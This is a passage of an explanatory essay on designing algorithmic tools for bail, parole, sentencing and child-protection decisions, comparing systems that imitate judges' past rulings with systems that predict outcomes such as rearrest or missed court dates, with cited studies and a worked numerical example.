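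An experiment on Hodgkin's disease shows that a model of experts' judgments can keep an error the experts share. Expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Dawes reports that the ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modelling the doctors at −0.01. Modelling removes noise from the ratings, but that doesn't make them related to survival. However, a model fitted to the survival times themselves could predict survival from the features the doctors had recorded. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find.

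All these experiments scored the copy against a known fact, such as a grade or a bankruptcy. Courts have such a fact for the forecasting part of a bail decision, and in the New York bail study a model trained to predict judges' decisions outperformed the judges. But no comparable fact shows whether a sentence was deserved, so the research on bootstrapping gives reason to think that a copied sentence is more consistent than the original, but not that it is more just.

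### Whom to copy

Pooling all judges' rulings gives each ruling one vote. Laqueur and Copus defend this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If 11 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time when each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 25 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. The theorem therefore supports copying all judges together only if they are right more often than not and vote independently, which they don't if they share a prejudice.

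A developer could instead copy only good judges, but would need a way to identify them. Choosing judges whose released defendants rarely miss court would indirectly give the tool an outcome objective, while relying on reputation among lawyers would lead it to reproduce whatever lawyers admire. Selecting judges also leaves less training data, and the Harris County cases come to only about 1,000 per magistrate. The choice of judges would matter a great deal to some defendants. Manchanda and colleagues' models of two magistrates gave opposite predictions in 94 per cent of the cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger.

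Asking a panel of judges to rule on the same old case files could avoid some of these problems. The developer could see directly where the judges disagree, and could tell them which grounds the statute allows. Labels collected this way are expensive, and judges may rule differently when they know that no one will go to jail.

Training on decisions that survived an appeal has drawbacks, even though a higher court has checked them. People appeal only some rulings, and the appealed cases differ from the rest. Appeal courts also often defer to the first judge, so a ruling can survive merely because it was tolerable. Laqueur and Copus recommend training on the lower court's decisions, even when the aim is to find rulings that a higher court would reverse, because lower court decisions are more numerous and come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on.

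### Parole and synthetic crowdsourcing

*A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* (Laqueur and Venancio) reports that California has more than 35,000 prisoners serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. The parole board must decide whether a prisoner would pose an unreasonable risk of danger if released, and it may consider any relevant and reliable information. Commissioners read the prisoner's file, which includes a psychological risk score, and usually talk to the prisoner for two to three hours. Because commissioners have so much latitude, the result may depend on who conducts the hearing, and outsiders have had few ways to check whether it does. *Project recon*, a dissertation that analysed transcripts of 35,105 of these hearings from 2007 to 2019, describes parole boards' decision processes as poorly documented and largely hidden from the public.

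Laqueur and Copus start from an ideal in which every commissioner votes on every case several times, in the morning and the afternoon, after a football win and after a loss, and the votes decide the case. No board could do this in practice, so they propose simulating it with a model and call this approach "synthetic" crowdsourcing.

A machine-learning model is trained on the board's past decisions and can use any recorded variable that helps predict them, whether or not commissioners relied on it. Its inputs exclude only variables with no bearing on the merits, such as the commissioner's identity, the time of day and the results of the preceding cases. The model therefore has to average over the effects of these variables. For each new case it gives a number g between 0 and 1, the estimated share of votes for release.

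The parole board would still decide every case as usual. Afterwards a computer would calculate |D − g|, where D is 1 if the board granted parole and 0 if it refused, and g is the predicted probability of a grant. Laqueur and Copus call this the decision's degree of error. If g is 0.1, a refusal scores 0.1 and a grant scores 0.9, so the grant would go near the top of a list for human review. If g is 0.5, either decision scores 0.5. Commissioners are divided on such a case, so neither decision is an outlier. *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, Copus's dissertation, tries the technique on California parole hearings, and *The Recon Approach* (2021) also proposes using models of past parole decisions to flag anomalous cases.

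The procedure depends on cases being assigned to commissioners at random. If a harsh commissioner always sits at one prison, a model trained without commissioners' names will predict harsher decisions for that prison, as if the location were part of the merits of each case. Laqueur and Copus also deliberately define error narrowly, counting a decision as wrong if most of the commissioners would disagree with it. A mistake that the whole board makes therefore gets an error score close to zero.

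An unusual ruling may also be correct. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that none of their good models of a magistrate could predict, which came to about 18 per cent of all cases. They read the paperwork for 100 of them, and every one had an innocent explanation. Some were form errors. In others the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard something at the hearing, for example that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A review list based on these records would have sent appeal judges many sound decisions and some clerical mistakes. That is tolerable if a person only takes a second look at each case. It would be more worrying if the magistrate had received the same model's advice before ruling, since the advice would have been wrong in exactly those cases where the hearing had revealed relevant information.

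### How closely models match judges

Attempts to predict court decisions are much older than today's language models. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed a public competition to forecast US Supreme Court decisions, with prizes of up to $10,000. At best, the crowd predicted more than eight in ten cases correctly (Legal Futures, *Crowdsourcing "can accurately predict court decisions 80% of time" says study*).

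Fairly simple models come close to reproducing judges' bail decisions. A fast-and-frugal tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop with an answer after any of them. Manchanda and colleagues cite 2001 work by Dhami and Ayton that fitted such trees to bail decisions in the United Kingdom and found that judges relied on a few cues in a consistent order.

In their own study, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But the researchers had first removed the 18 per cent of cases that no good model could predict, which was bound to raise the scores. For the magistrate they call Judge 4, the best tree matched 66 per cent of the rulings before the removal, and a tree fitted afterwards matched 92 per cent. The researchers regard the removed cases as noise, which is reasonable for a study of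 how magistrates think. An advisory tool would have to deal with such cases, so the lower figures are the better guide to its performance.

The magistrates also followed different rules. Age mattered for all 21, and being African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12, although the ranking does not show whether it counted for or against a defendant. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76 per cent of the time, and two different magistrates agreed about 55 per cent of the time. They describe 55 per cent as close to random guessing. That benchmark is doubtful, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so the rulings in two cases drawn at random would match about 71 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent average also gives every pair of magistrates equal weight, so a few magistrates with unusual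 release rates could pull it down. The gap of about 20 points between same-magistrate and different-magistrate agreement is more informative. It suggests that a good part of the variation a pooled model averages away comes from disagreement about policy, and less of it from carelessness.

Large language models offer another route, since they can process a whole case file without a table of variables. But training on many judgments doesn't by itself make them behave like judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the Spamann and Klöhn experiment, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case in which 31 American federal judges had responded more to a sympathetic defendant than to precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had. None of the various prompts Posner and Saran then tried made the model act more like the judges.

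Whether this counts against the model depends on the objective. The model failed to imitate the judges, but it arguably applied the law better than they did, because sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant. The result comes from one case and a model that several newer generations have replaced, so it is weak evidence of how today's systems would rule. But it shows that a developer who wants a system to imitate judges has to train and test it for that. Posner and Saran argue in their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), that AI should support human judgment and not replicate it in its entirety.

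*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human parole decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. A sample of that size can measure a model's overall rate of agreement only to within about eight percentage points either way, and estimates for any one type of offence are less precise.

### Labels made for another purpose

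A model can also fail to reproduce human judgment because no one ever made the judgment it is supposed to copy. *When AI Plays Judge* (Zewe, 2023) describes a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who noticed that people answer differently when asked about facts than when asked about a rule. The researchers collected four datasets, each with a made-up policy. In one, an apartment building banned aggressive dogs. One group, who did not know about the ban, looked at photographs and said whether certain features were present, such as an aggressive appearance. The researchers worked out from these answers whether each dog broke the ban. Another group read the policy and said whether each dog violated it.

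The researchers counted significantly more violations from the descriptive answers than from the normative ones, in which people judged whether an item broke the rule. The average difference ranged from 8 per cent for photographs of clothing under a dress code to 20 per cent for the dogs. The researchers then trained one model on each type of label for one of the policies. The model trained on descriptive labels was less accurate at judging violations and more often reported violations where there were none. It did even worse on items that had divided the human labellers. The experiment did not test why the two kinds of answer differed, but Aparna Balagopalan, the study's lead author, suggests that people think about rule violations differently and are generally more lenient when they make a normative decision.

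Past bail rulings are normative labels, since a judge made each one knowing what would follow. A developer with no usable rulings might instead pay people to answer questions about transcripts, such as whether the defendant made a threat, and use a formula to turn the answers into a verdict. On this evidence, such a tool could be harsher than the court it is meant to copy. However, the study's participants were not judges, and the researchers want to repeat it with experts such as lawyers. Zewe's article suggests that a model of reoffending could be too strict for the same reason, but that reason doesn't apply to a model trained on later arrests, because no labeller decides whether an arrest took place.

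The remedy is to collect labels in the setting where the tool will be used. The researchers also hope to test whether a small set of normative labels could correct a model already trained on descriptions.

### Old decisions, feedback and missing reasons

Even a system that copied judges perfectly would reflect how they decided cases in the past. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that courts normally change their practice in small steps, as judges meet new situations and younger judges replace older ones. A trained model changes only when someone decides to retrain it and pays for the work. People who use the system may also come to see its limits as natural. Judges could override it, but Crootof points out that overrides are meant for exceptional cases. When social attitudes shift, the outdated advice affects ordinary cases too.

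Court data can quickly become outdated when the rules change. Harris County's records go back to 2009, but a court-approved settlement changed its misdemeanour bail system in 2019, and Manchanda and colleagues used only the years after it. A model trained on the earlier decade would have recommended practices that the county had agreed to abandon. After a reform of this kind, imitation is of little use until new rulings accumulate.

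The obvious response is to retrain the system often. Crootof cites a suggestion by the law professor Eugene Volokh that courts replace AI judges every three years. She also accepts that a society may sometimes want to keep a norm from changing, as it does with a constitution. Retraining works less well once judges start following the system's advice, because the decisions used as new training labels then reflect the old model's output.

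Suppose opinion changes, and judges who decide for themselves would now detain only 40 of every 100 defendants like the woman in the example. The tool still advises detention, because its data say 70 per cent. Let w be the share of rulings that simply follow the advice. The detention rate in the new data is then

w + (1 − w) × 0.4.

If half the rulings follow the advice, this comes to 70 per cent, and the retrained model gives the same prediction as before. The advice stays at "detain" as long as the rate is above one half, which happens whenever w is more than one sixth. Showing judges the percentage instead of a verdict helps somewhat. If each judge settled halfway between the displayed figure and the new 40 per cent, successive models would predict 70, 55 and 47.5 per cent, drifting towards 40.

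A court can break the feedback loop by having judges record a provisional decision before they see the advice, or by withholding the advice in a random sample of cases and training only on those. Laqueur and Copus argue that their model doesn't influence the original decisions, because it only picks decisions for review, so those decisions can be used to train the next model. Their argument is mostly convincing, but commissioners who know that unusual grants of parole attract scrutiny have a reason to avoid them. Crootof similarly argues that judges who face more criticism for departing from a recommendation have an incentive to follow it.

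A copied verdict also leaves out much of what a court produces. The Harris County bail form has a space for the reasons and the evidence relied on, but a model trained only on the type of bond leaves these out. Blass generalises the point using behavioural equivalence, a concept from computer science. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so whether they are equivalent depends on which outputs the observer looks at. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard sees no difference between washing up by hand and using a dishwasher, but the parent who does the washing does. Similarly, an appeal court may see no difference between a judge's order and an identical one from a machine, while the defendant, the victim and the public may each find something missing from the machine's.

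Blass sorts these losses by whether they affect the information that reaches outsiders, the reasoning behind a decision, the result itself, or how people can take part. He adds that changing one part of the system often affects another. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was meant to make sentences more uniform, but it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals rather than risk a guideline sentence at trial. Publishing predictions of bail rulings could affect bargaining similarly.

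When the system only advises, most of this loss is avoidable. The hearing still takes place, the defendant speaks, and the judge has to write reasons. The remaining risk is that a judge who has seen a prediction of "70 per cent" writes reasons to fit it. A court could reduce that risk by releasing the prediction only after the judge has noted the main facts.

### The case for imitation

A system trained to copy judges can serve goals that no one has written down. Two men in the Harris County records faced the same charge, a Class A misdemeanour for assaulting a family member. The magistrate gave one a personal bond and refused it to the other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The data had no column for the intensity of an assault. A designer working from a list of official goals might not have thought to add one, but a model given the magistrates' notes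 would learn that intensity affected their decisions. Rulings also reflect some balance between liberty and safety, so a system that copies them reproduces that balance without the designer having to choose it. Working out what weights the judges used is a separate problem.

Imitation also works for questions that later outcomes can't settle. Laqueur and Copus note that no later event shows whether a workplace was hostile or a contract was breached, but every court has a record of its own decisions on such questions.

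Finally, a system that copies judges departs less from existing practice than one that pursues a new target, so lawyers are more likely to know already how to spot and appeal its mistakes. This argument is strongest where judges largely agree and where the law lets them weigh many things at once, as in sentencing. It is weaker for bail in a state like New York, where the statute names a single purpose and past rulings may have served others. And in a place like Harris County, a model trained on all the magistrates' decisions together would apply an average of 21 different policies, which may not match any magistrate's practice.

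## Choosing a social outcome and the data that stand for it

A designer who decides against copying judges might begin with the instruction "reduce crime", but a computer can't act on that until someone defines it precisely. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simpler task, finding the typical length of 100,000 probation sentences. The answer is the median if "typical" means the length with the smallest total distance from all the sentences, and the mean if it means the length with the smallest total of squared distances. Defining "reduce crime" requires more choices: which offences count, who commits them, over what period, and what record proves that they happened.

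The New York bail study that Winter describes is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), and its figures vary widely with the outcome measured. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.2 per cent missed a court date. Police rearrested 25.8 per cent before the case ended, but only 3.7 per cent for a violent crime and 1.9 per cent for murder, rape or robbery. Any of these figures could be reported as the crime rate. Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates in New York, because state law makes that the relevant risk. In a second dataset, from 40 large urban counties, they use it for either a missed date or a rearrest.

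These outcomes tend to occur in the same people, so choosing the wrong one does less damage. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on missed court dates alone. Of the released defendants it placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, 56.3 per cent missed court and 62.7 per cent were arrested for a new offence. But only 4.8 per cent were arrested for murder, rape or robbery, so if a court detained the whole group to prevent those crimes, about 19 in 20 of the people it held would not have been arrested for one. In simulations, a model trained on violent crimes prevented more of them than the model trained on missed court dates, cutting murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3 per cent without increasing detentions.

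The period over which rearrests are counted also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues count them until the case ends, so a defendant whose case lasts a year has far longer to be rearrested than one whose case closes in two months. A model trained on that label partly predicts how slow the court is. A fixed window, such as 90 days after release, avoids this problem but ignores everything later. The label also leaves out what defendants do in jail, such as assaulting a cellmate. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, note that the count of pretrial crimes by a detained person is zero by construction.

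### From a crime to a record of it

If a defendant on release steals a bicycle and the owner doesn't call the police, the theft leaves no record. In most years, according to the US government's survey of crime victims, police hear about fewer than half of violent crimes and an even smaller share of thefts. Most theft reports don't name the thief, so they can't serve as labels for particular defendants. Some reports are also mistaken, for example when the owner's brother had borrowed the bicycle.

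Arrest records link a person to a suspected crime, but they omit every crime the police don't solve and include people who did nothing. Counting only the arrests that prosecutors charge removes some of the weak ones, but also some real crimes, for instance when a frightened witness withdraws. In the New York data, courts adjourned 131,731 of about 1.46 million cases "in contemplation of dismissal", which means the charge is dropped if the person stays out of trouble for a while. If someone on bail is arrested and the new case ends this way, a rearrest label still counts that case as a crime.

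A conviction is the best evidence that the person committed the crime, but convictions leave out more crimes than any other record, and they may come long after the bail decision they are meant to help evaluate. The recorded offence may also differ from the one committed. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that 90 to 95 per cent of convictions come from plea bargains, in which a burglary can be reduced to trespass.

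Each of these records is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A proxy that missed crimes at random would understate everyone's risk in the same proportion and leave the ranking of defendants intact. Police attention isn't random, though. Let c be the chance that a released person commits a crime and q the chance that the crime leads to an arrest. Ignoring false arrests, the chance of rearrest is

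a = c × q.

If c is 20 per cent in two neighbourhoods but police patrol the first more heavily, q might be 0.5 there and 0.25 in the second. The rearrest rates would then be 10 per cent and 5 per cent. With a detention threshold of 7 per cent, a model that predicts rearrest accurately would advise jail for residents of the first neighbourhood and release for residents of the second, although both groups offend at the same rate.

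Removing addresses from the inputs would help only a little. People in the heavily patrolled area also get longer arrest records for the same conduct, and prior record is a main input to nearly every tool. Testing the model on new arrests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test data have the same distortion as the training data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that police resources vary over time and from place to place, so a tool can drift even when people's behavior doesn't change.

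Designers can reduce the distortion by counting only serious violent crimes, where police have less discretion about whether to act, but arrests for these crimes are much rarer. At the New York rates, 258 of 1,000 released defendants would be rearrested, but only 19 would be arrested for murder, rape or robbery. A small county could wait years for enough cases to train or even check a model.

### Missed court dates

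Data on failure to appear are more reliable than data on rearrest because the court directly observes who misses a hearing, regardless of how heavily police patrol the defendant's street. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore place more confidence in studies that use failure to appear than in studies of rearrest.

The meaning of a recorded missed court date is less clear. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, list deliberate avoidance, trouble with work, childcare or transport, and forgetfulness as likely causes. A man who has fled the country and a woman whose bus broke down get the same label. If a bail law is meant to stop people from escaping trial, a model trained on all missed dates mostly learns to predict absences that have other causes.

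The usual record also depends partly on judges' discretion. Many researchers count bench warrants, the arrest orders judges issue when defendants miss court. In some states a judge can decline to issue one if the person had a good excuse, such as illness, so a lenient judge's defendants look more reliable. The rate also depends on whether researchers count warrants at a single court date or over a longer period. In Santa Clara County, California, 12.1 per cent of public defender clients who got no reminders received a warrant at their next court date, and 20.7 per cent received at least one over the whole study. A threshold that suits the first figure would be far too strict for the second.

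A court could distinguish flight from forgetfulness, though imperfectly, by recording whether the person returned to court unprompted within, say, a month. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that people with open warrants typically return only after an unrelated encounter with police, such as a traffic stop, so the label would again reflect police attention.

### Omitted payoffs

Even a perfect record of reoffending would be an incomplete target for some decisions. Suppose a judge sentences two people. One is a 60-year-old bookkeeper who stole the savings of 40 pensioners and has a 5 per cent chance of reoffending. The other is the 20-year-old shoplifter, whose chance is 50 per cent. The judge sends the bookkeeper to prison for three years and fines the shoplifter. A model that ranks people by their risk of reoffending would place the shoplifter above the bookkeeper, and the judge's decisions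 would count as a serious mistake in an evaluation based on reoffending alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain why that doesn't follow. The judge may have forecast both risks correctly and punished the bookkeeper because the crime was serious. Deterrence, retribution and remorse are omitted payoffs, meaning that they bear on a sentence but the data contain no measure of them. A tool that predicts reoffending better than judges do improves only one input to the sentence, so a court that followed it could still hand out worse sentences overall. The researchers compare this with a familiar statistical error, in which a study of causes leaves out a variable that is related to the outcome. When someone uses predictions to make decisions, a missing variable does harm if it is related to what the decision is meant to achieve.

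One way around the problem is to ask judges directly for their forecasts. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between forecast and result was only about 0.2. A model that beat that figure would forecast reoffending better than those judges did, but its sentences would not necessarily be better.

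Bail is less exposed to this error, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues chose it. By law, the judge must predict one or two events and set aside guilt and punishment, so a model of the decision leaves out fewer goals. Researchers can also check for the most likely omissions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model could achieve its gains without increasing violent crime or widening racial gaps in detention. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the gains also held up when Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for judges who consider a defendant's job or marital status. Ludwig and Mullainathan say such checks are not yet standard practice. The checks also can't cover considerations that the data don't record, such as a sick parent who depends on the defendant.

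### An outcome that is an official decision

Child protection offers the clearest case of a target that looks like an outcome but is partly a decision. Since 2016, call staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate after calls about suspected child neglect. *The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU audit that treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions, notes that the tool doesn't apply to calls alleging abuse or severe neglect, which the county must investigate anyway.

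Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated page for the public, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Another undated county page with the same title says that a higher score means a greater chance of out-of-home placement. The technical documents support the second description. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the methodology report by the tool's builders, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe a first version with two targets: removal of the child from home within two years, and a new call about a child whose case the county had not investigated. The second version kept only court-ordered removal. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also states that the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

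The builders had good reasons to drop repeat calls. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and Black children are more overrepresented in calls than at any other stage of the process. But removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because some children suffer neglect that no one discovers, and judges remove some children who would have been safe at home.

Predicting removal is therefore partly imitation. The label is a judge's order, and the judge relies on what caseworkers investigate and recommend. If judges and caseworkers removed children more readily from families with a history of mental health treatment, the model would learn to give those families higher scores. The imitation is only partial because the tool advises call screeners but predicts what a court will decide much later, after an investigation has produced evidence about the child. The county also hides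 the score from investigators, so it can't sway their findings. The score can still affect whether a family is investigated, and a family that isn't investigated is unlikely to lose a child.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger. To test this, they linked the scores to records from the local children's hospital. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls, and for injuries classed as abusive they were 1.46 times as high. They used cancer as a control because a neglect score shouldn't predict it. Across all children the link with cancer was weak and uncertain, and they concluded that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. But among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk call, which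 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent contact with hospitals. Still, the injury results are evidence that the score contains information about harm, and few court tools have had a comparable check against records from outside the justice system.

Courts use similar labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say officials can accurately measure both missed court dates and failures to comply with parole conditions. That seems too generous for parole violations, because parole officers choose which late arrivals and failed drug tests to report. A model trained on parole violations would therefore partly imitate parole officers.

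### How accurate the predictions are

Once a designer has chosen a label, the share of correct predictions can be a misleading test of the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group in which fewer than 5 per cent reoffend. A useless model that predicts that no one will reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

AUC avoids this by testing only the ranking. Suppose a court releases ten people and two of them miss court. Pairing each of those two with each of the eight who came makes 16 pairs. If the person who missed court had the higher score in 11 of them, the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. That is typical of the tools courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite an older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries, which found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

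Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the actual rates of failure. Of every 200 people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10 per cent risk, about 20 will fail. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all its predictions leaves the AUC unchanged, but a person with a true risk of 35 per cent who was correctly scored before would now be given 17.5 per cent and fall below a detention threshold of 20 per cent. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore needs to know how well the model is calibrated, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few validation studies report this. Researchers who have checked calibration have found mixed results. In Kentucky, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, white defendants had a higher crime rate than Black defendants at some PSA scores and a lower one at others.

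Neither measure shows whether the label was a good choice. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the model that sends only one of them to jail is perfectly calibrated for rearrest. The Allegheny tool's second version has an AUC of about 0.76, higher than that of most court tools, but removals may simply be easier to predict than crimes. Small technical errors can also raise the AUC. The builders found they had overstated the first version's AUC because some children in the test data had siblings in the training data.

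Calibration can also fail when a court starts helping defendants. Many pretrial tools were trained on data from years in which defendants got no reminders of their court dates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that these tools may overstate the risk for people who now get reminders.

### Risk and the effect of an intervention

A risk score describes what will probably happen under the usual arrangements, and a judge has to choose between arrangements. Let r₀ be the chance that a defendant misses court if released with no help, and r₁ the chance after the court takes some measure. The benefit of the measure is

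r₀ − r₁.

For jail, r₁ is practically zero, so the benefit equals r₀, and a risk score is enough to rank defendants by how many missed dates their detention would prevent. Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by arguing that the effect of jail on flight is known and only the risk is unknown. For a text message or a bus ticket, r₁ is unknown as well. If the shoplifter is avoiding court on purpose, a reminder might lower his risk only from 50 per cent to 48. The same reminder might lower the risk of a night-shift worker who mixes up her dates from 30 per cent to 10. The message would then reduce her risk ten times as much as his, even though his risk is higher.

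In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that courts should treat bail as a moment to intervene and ask under what conditions a person would succeed on release. Standard risk models can't identify those conditions, because they pick out factors that correlate with crime whether or not they cause it. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example in which intensive policing causes both more rearrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, so a court might order therapy for it, but the therapy would not reduce rearrests because the policing would be unchanged. They recommend using machine learning to suggest possible causes and randomised experiments to test them. They also cite a large survey in which only 16 per cent of evaluations of criminal justice programmes in the United States used such experiments.

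Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, goes further and would rule out predictions about individuals in punishment and policing. Sabera argues that people may be punished only for what they have done, and that algorithms should be used only to find causes of crime that long-term policy could address. The argument is strong for sentencing but less helpful at a bail hearing, where the judge must decide today about one person who has not yet been found guilty. Sabera would allow preventive detention in rare, grave cases on the basis of the person's own highly suspicious actions, but judging from those actions how dangerous someone is still requires a forecast.

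The proposal to study interventions also depends on there being one that works, and for missed court dates there is. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara County public defender to receive either text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date, or none. The messages reduced warrants at the next court date from 12.1 to 9.7 per cent, and the share of clients whom judges sent to jail over a missed date from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent. They cost about 60 cents per person per case and prevented one jailing for every 71 people, so each jailing avoided cost roughly $43. That estimate is imprecise, but the whole range compatible with the data, from about $23 to $300, is cheap.

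The Santa Clara trial is the best evidence so far because it covers felonies as well as minor charges and tracks whether people were jailed. Of five earlier randomised trials of text reminders, two found clear reductions in missed court dates, of 26 and 39 per cent, and three found no statistically significant effect. None had shown a reduction in jailing. But all the clients in Santa Clara were already free to come to court, so the trial doesn't show that text reminders would get the people whom judges now detain to appear.

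In the trial, about half the clients who were sent messages replied to confirm that they would attend. Only 2.9 per cent of them got a warrant at the next date, against 16.8 per cent of those who didn't confirm. A reply therefore predicts attendance well, but this doesn't show that making everyone reply would improve attendance, because reliable people may simply be more likely to answer.

### Designing for the effect

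Some people know when they are due in court but can't get there. The Nation (2026) describes a defendant who was considering a six-hour walk to a hearing when a nonprofit with a state grant offered him a free ride. His risk of missing court was high because he lacked transport, a problem that one car ride could solve.

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how a system could choose whom to offer a ride to court. The system estimates how much a ride would raise each person's chance of attending, divides that by the cost of the ride, and offers rides to the people with the highest results until the money runs out. In a test on the records of 22,283 Santa Clara cases, with rides at $5 a mile, this rule favoured people who lived near the courthouse because their rides were cheap. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away, and with a budget of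 $80,000 the system spent an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

No one had asked for that result, and it followed from an objective that counted only attendance. The researchers therefore let officials write their other preferences into the objective. In simplified form, the system chooses the policy that maximises

V − λ × (differences in spending between groups),

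within the budget. V is the total value of the results, and it can give more weight to people who often meet the police and would soon land in jail on an open warrant. The number λ states how much attendance officials would give up for more equal spending. In a survey of 136 Americans, most were willing to give up some, though they disagreed about how much. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the approach consequentialist because it starts from the results people want, whereas the usual approach imposes a fairness rule on the predictions. American law forbids optimising for equality between racial groups in some settings, so not every λ would be available to a court.

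The Santa Clara simulation assumed that everyone offered a ride would attend. Under that assumption r₁ is zero, as it is for jail, and the benefit of a ride again equals the risk. The figures therefore can't show whether rides most help the people at highest risk, and finding that out takes a field experiment. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failure to appear in criminal court* describes one in Seattle, where public defender clients received no subsidy or a transit card with either $15 of credit or two to three months of free travel, but COVID-19 ended enrolment early.

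## Comparing the two objectives on the same bail cases

A court that jails more people before trial will have fewer missed court dates and fewer new arrests whatever system advises it, because people in jail can't skip hearings or commit burglaries. A fair comparison of an imitation objective with an outcome objective therefore requires giving both systems the same defendants and letting them detain the same number. Alternatively, it can hold the number of missed dates or arrests fixed and compare how many people each system has to detain.

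In an invented example, a court handles 1,000 defendants in four groups, and everyone within a group has identical files. The table gives each group's true chance of rearrest after release, which no real court would know, and the number of people detained under each approach.

| Group | People | Risk of rearrest | Detained by judges | Detained in the predicted judge's order | Detained in order of risk |
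|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 400 | 5% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious charges | 300 | 15% | 135 | 150 | 0 |
| Minor charges | 200 | 30% | 20 | 0 | 150 |
| Highest risk | 100 | 50% | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Total detained | | | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Expected rearrests | | | 119 | 102.5 | 80 |

The judges react strongly to the charge. They detain 45 per cent of the people with serious charges and 10 per cent of those with minor ones, although the risk is twice as high in the group with minor charges. The people they release account for

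360 × 0.05 + 165 × 0.15 + 180 × 0.30 + 45 × 0.50 ≈ 119

expected rearrests. Choosing the 250 by lot would leave about 131, so the judges do have some skill.

A predicted judge learns from past cases that judges detain 10, 45, 10 and 55 per cent of the four groups. A system with an imitation objective could rank defendants by these figures and advise detaining the 250 who rank highest. It would select all 100 people in the highest-risk group and 150 people with serious charges, leaving 102.5 expected rearrests. A system that ranks by risk would select the same 100 people and 150 of those with minor charges, leaving 80 expected rearrests.

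The order is the same when rearrests are held at the judges' level. The judges detained 250 defendants and had 119 rearrests. Matching that number of rearrests takes about 138 detentions with the predicted judge's ranking and about 119 with the risk ranking (it is a coincidence that this equals the number of rearrests).

The copy does better than the judges because it is consistent, as in judgmental bootstrapping. The judges released 45 of the 100 highest-risk defendants and jailed 40 people with a 5 per cent risk, for reasons unrelated to risk in this example. But the copy reproduces the judges' shared overreaction to serious charges, so it jails 150 people with a 15 per cent risk instead of 150 people with a 30 per cent risk. Swapping the two groups would prevent another 150 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 22.5 rearrests, which is the entire difference in rearrests between the two systems.

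The results also depend on the rule that turns predictions into advice. If the imitation system advised detention only where most judges would detain, it would recommend detaining only the highest-risk group, leaving 125 rearrests. A risk ranking limited to 100 detentions would select the same people, so in this court the two objectives differ only on whom to detain after that group.

### Outcomes that no one observes

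Real courts don't know each defendant's true risk, and they have outcomes only for the people judges released, a problem called selective labels. In the example of the 45-year-old woman, outcomes are missing for 70 of the 100 earlier defendants. The missing outcomes limit what a model can learn from, but they are a bigger problem for evaluating whether its advice would have been better than the judges' decisions.

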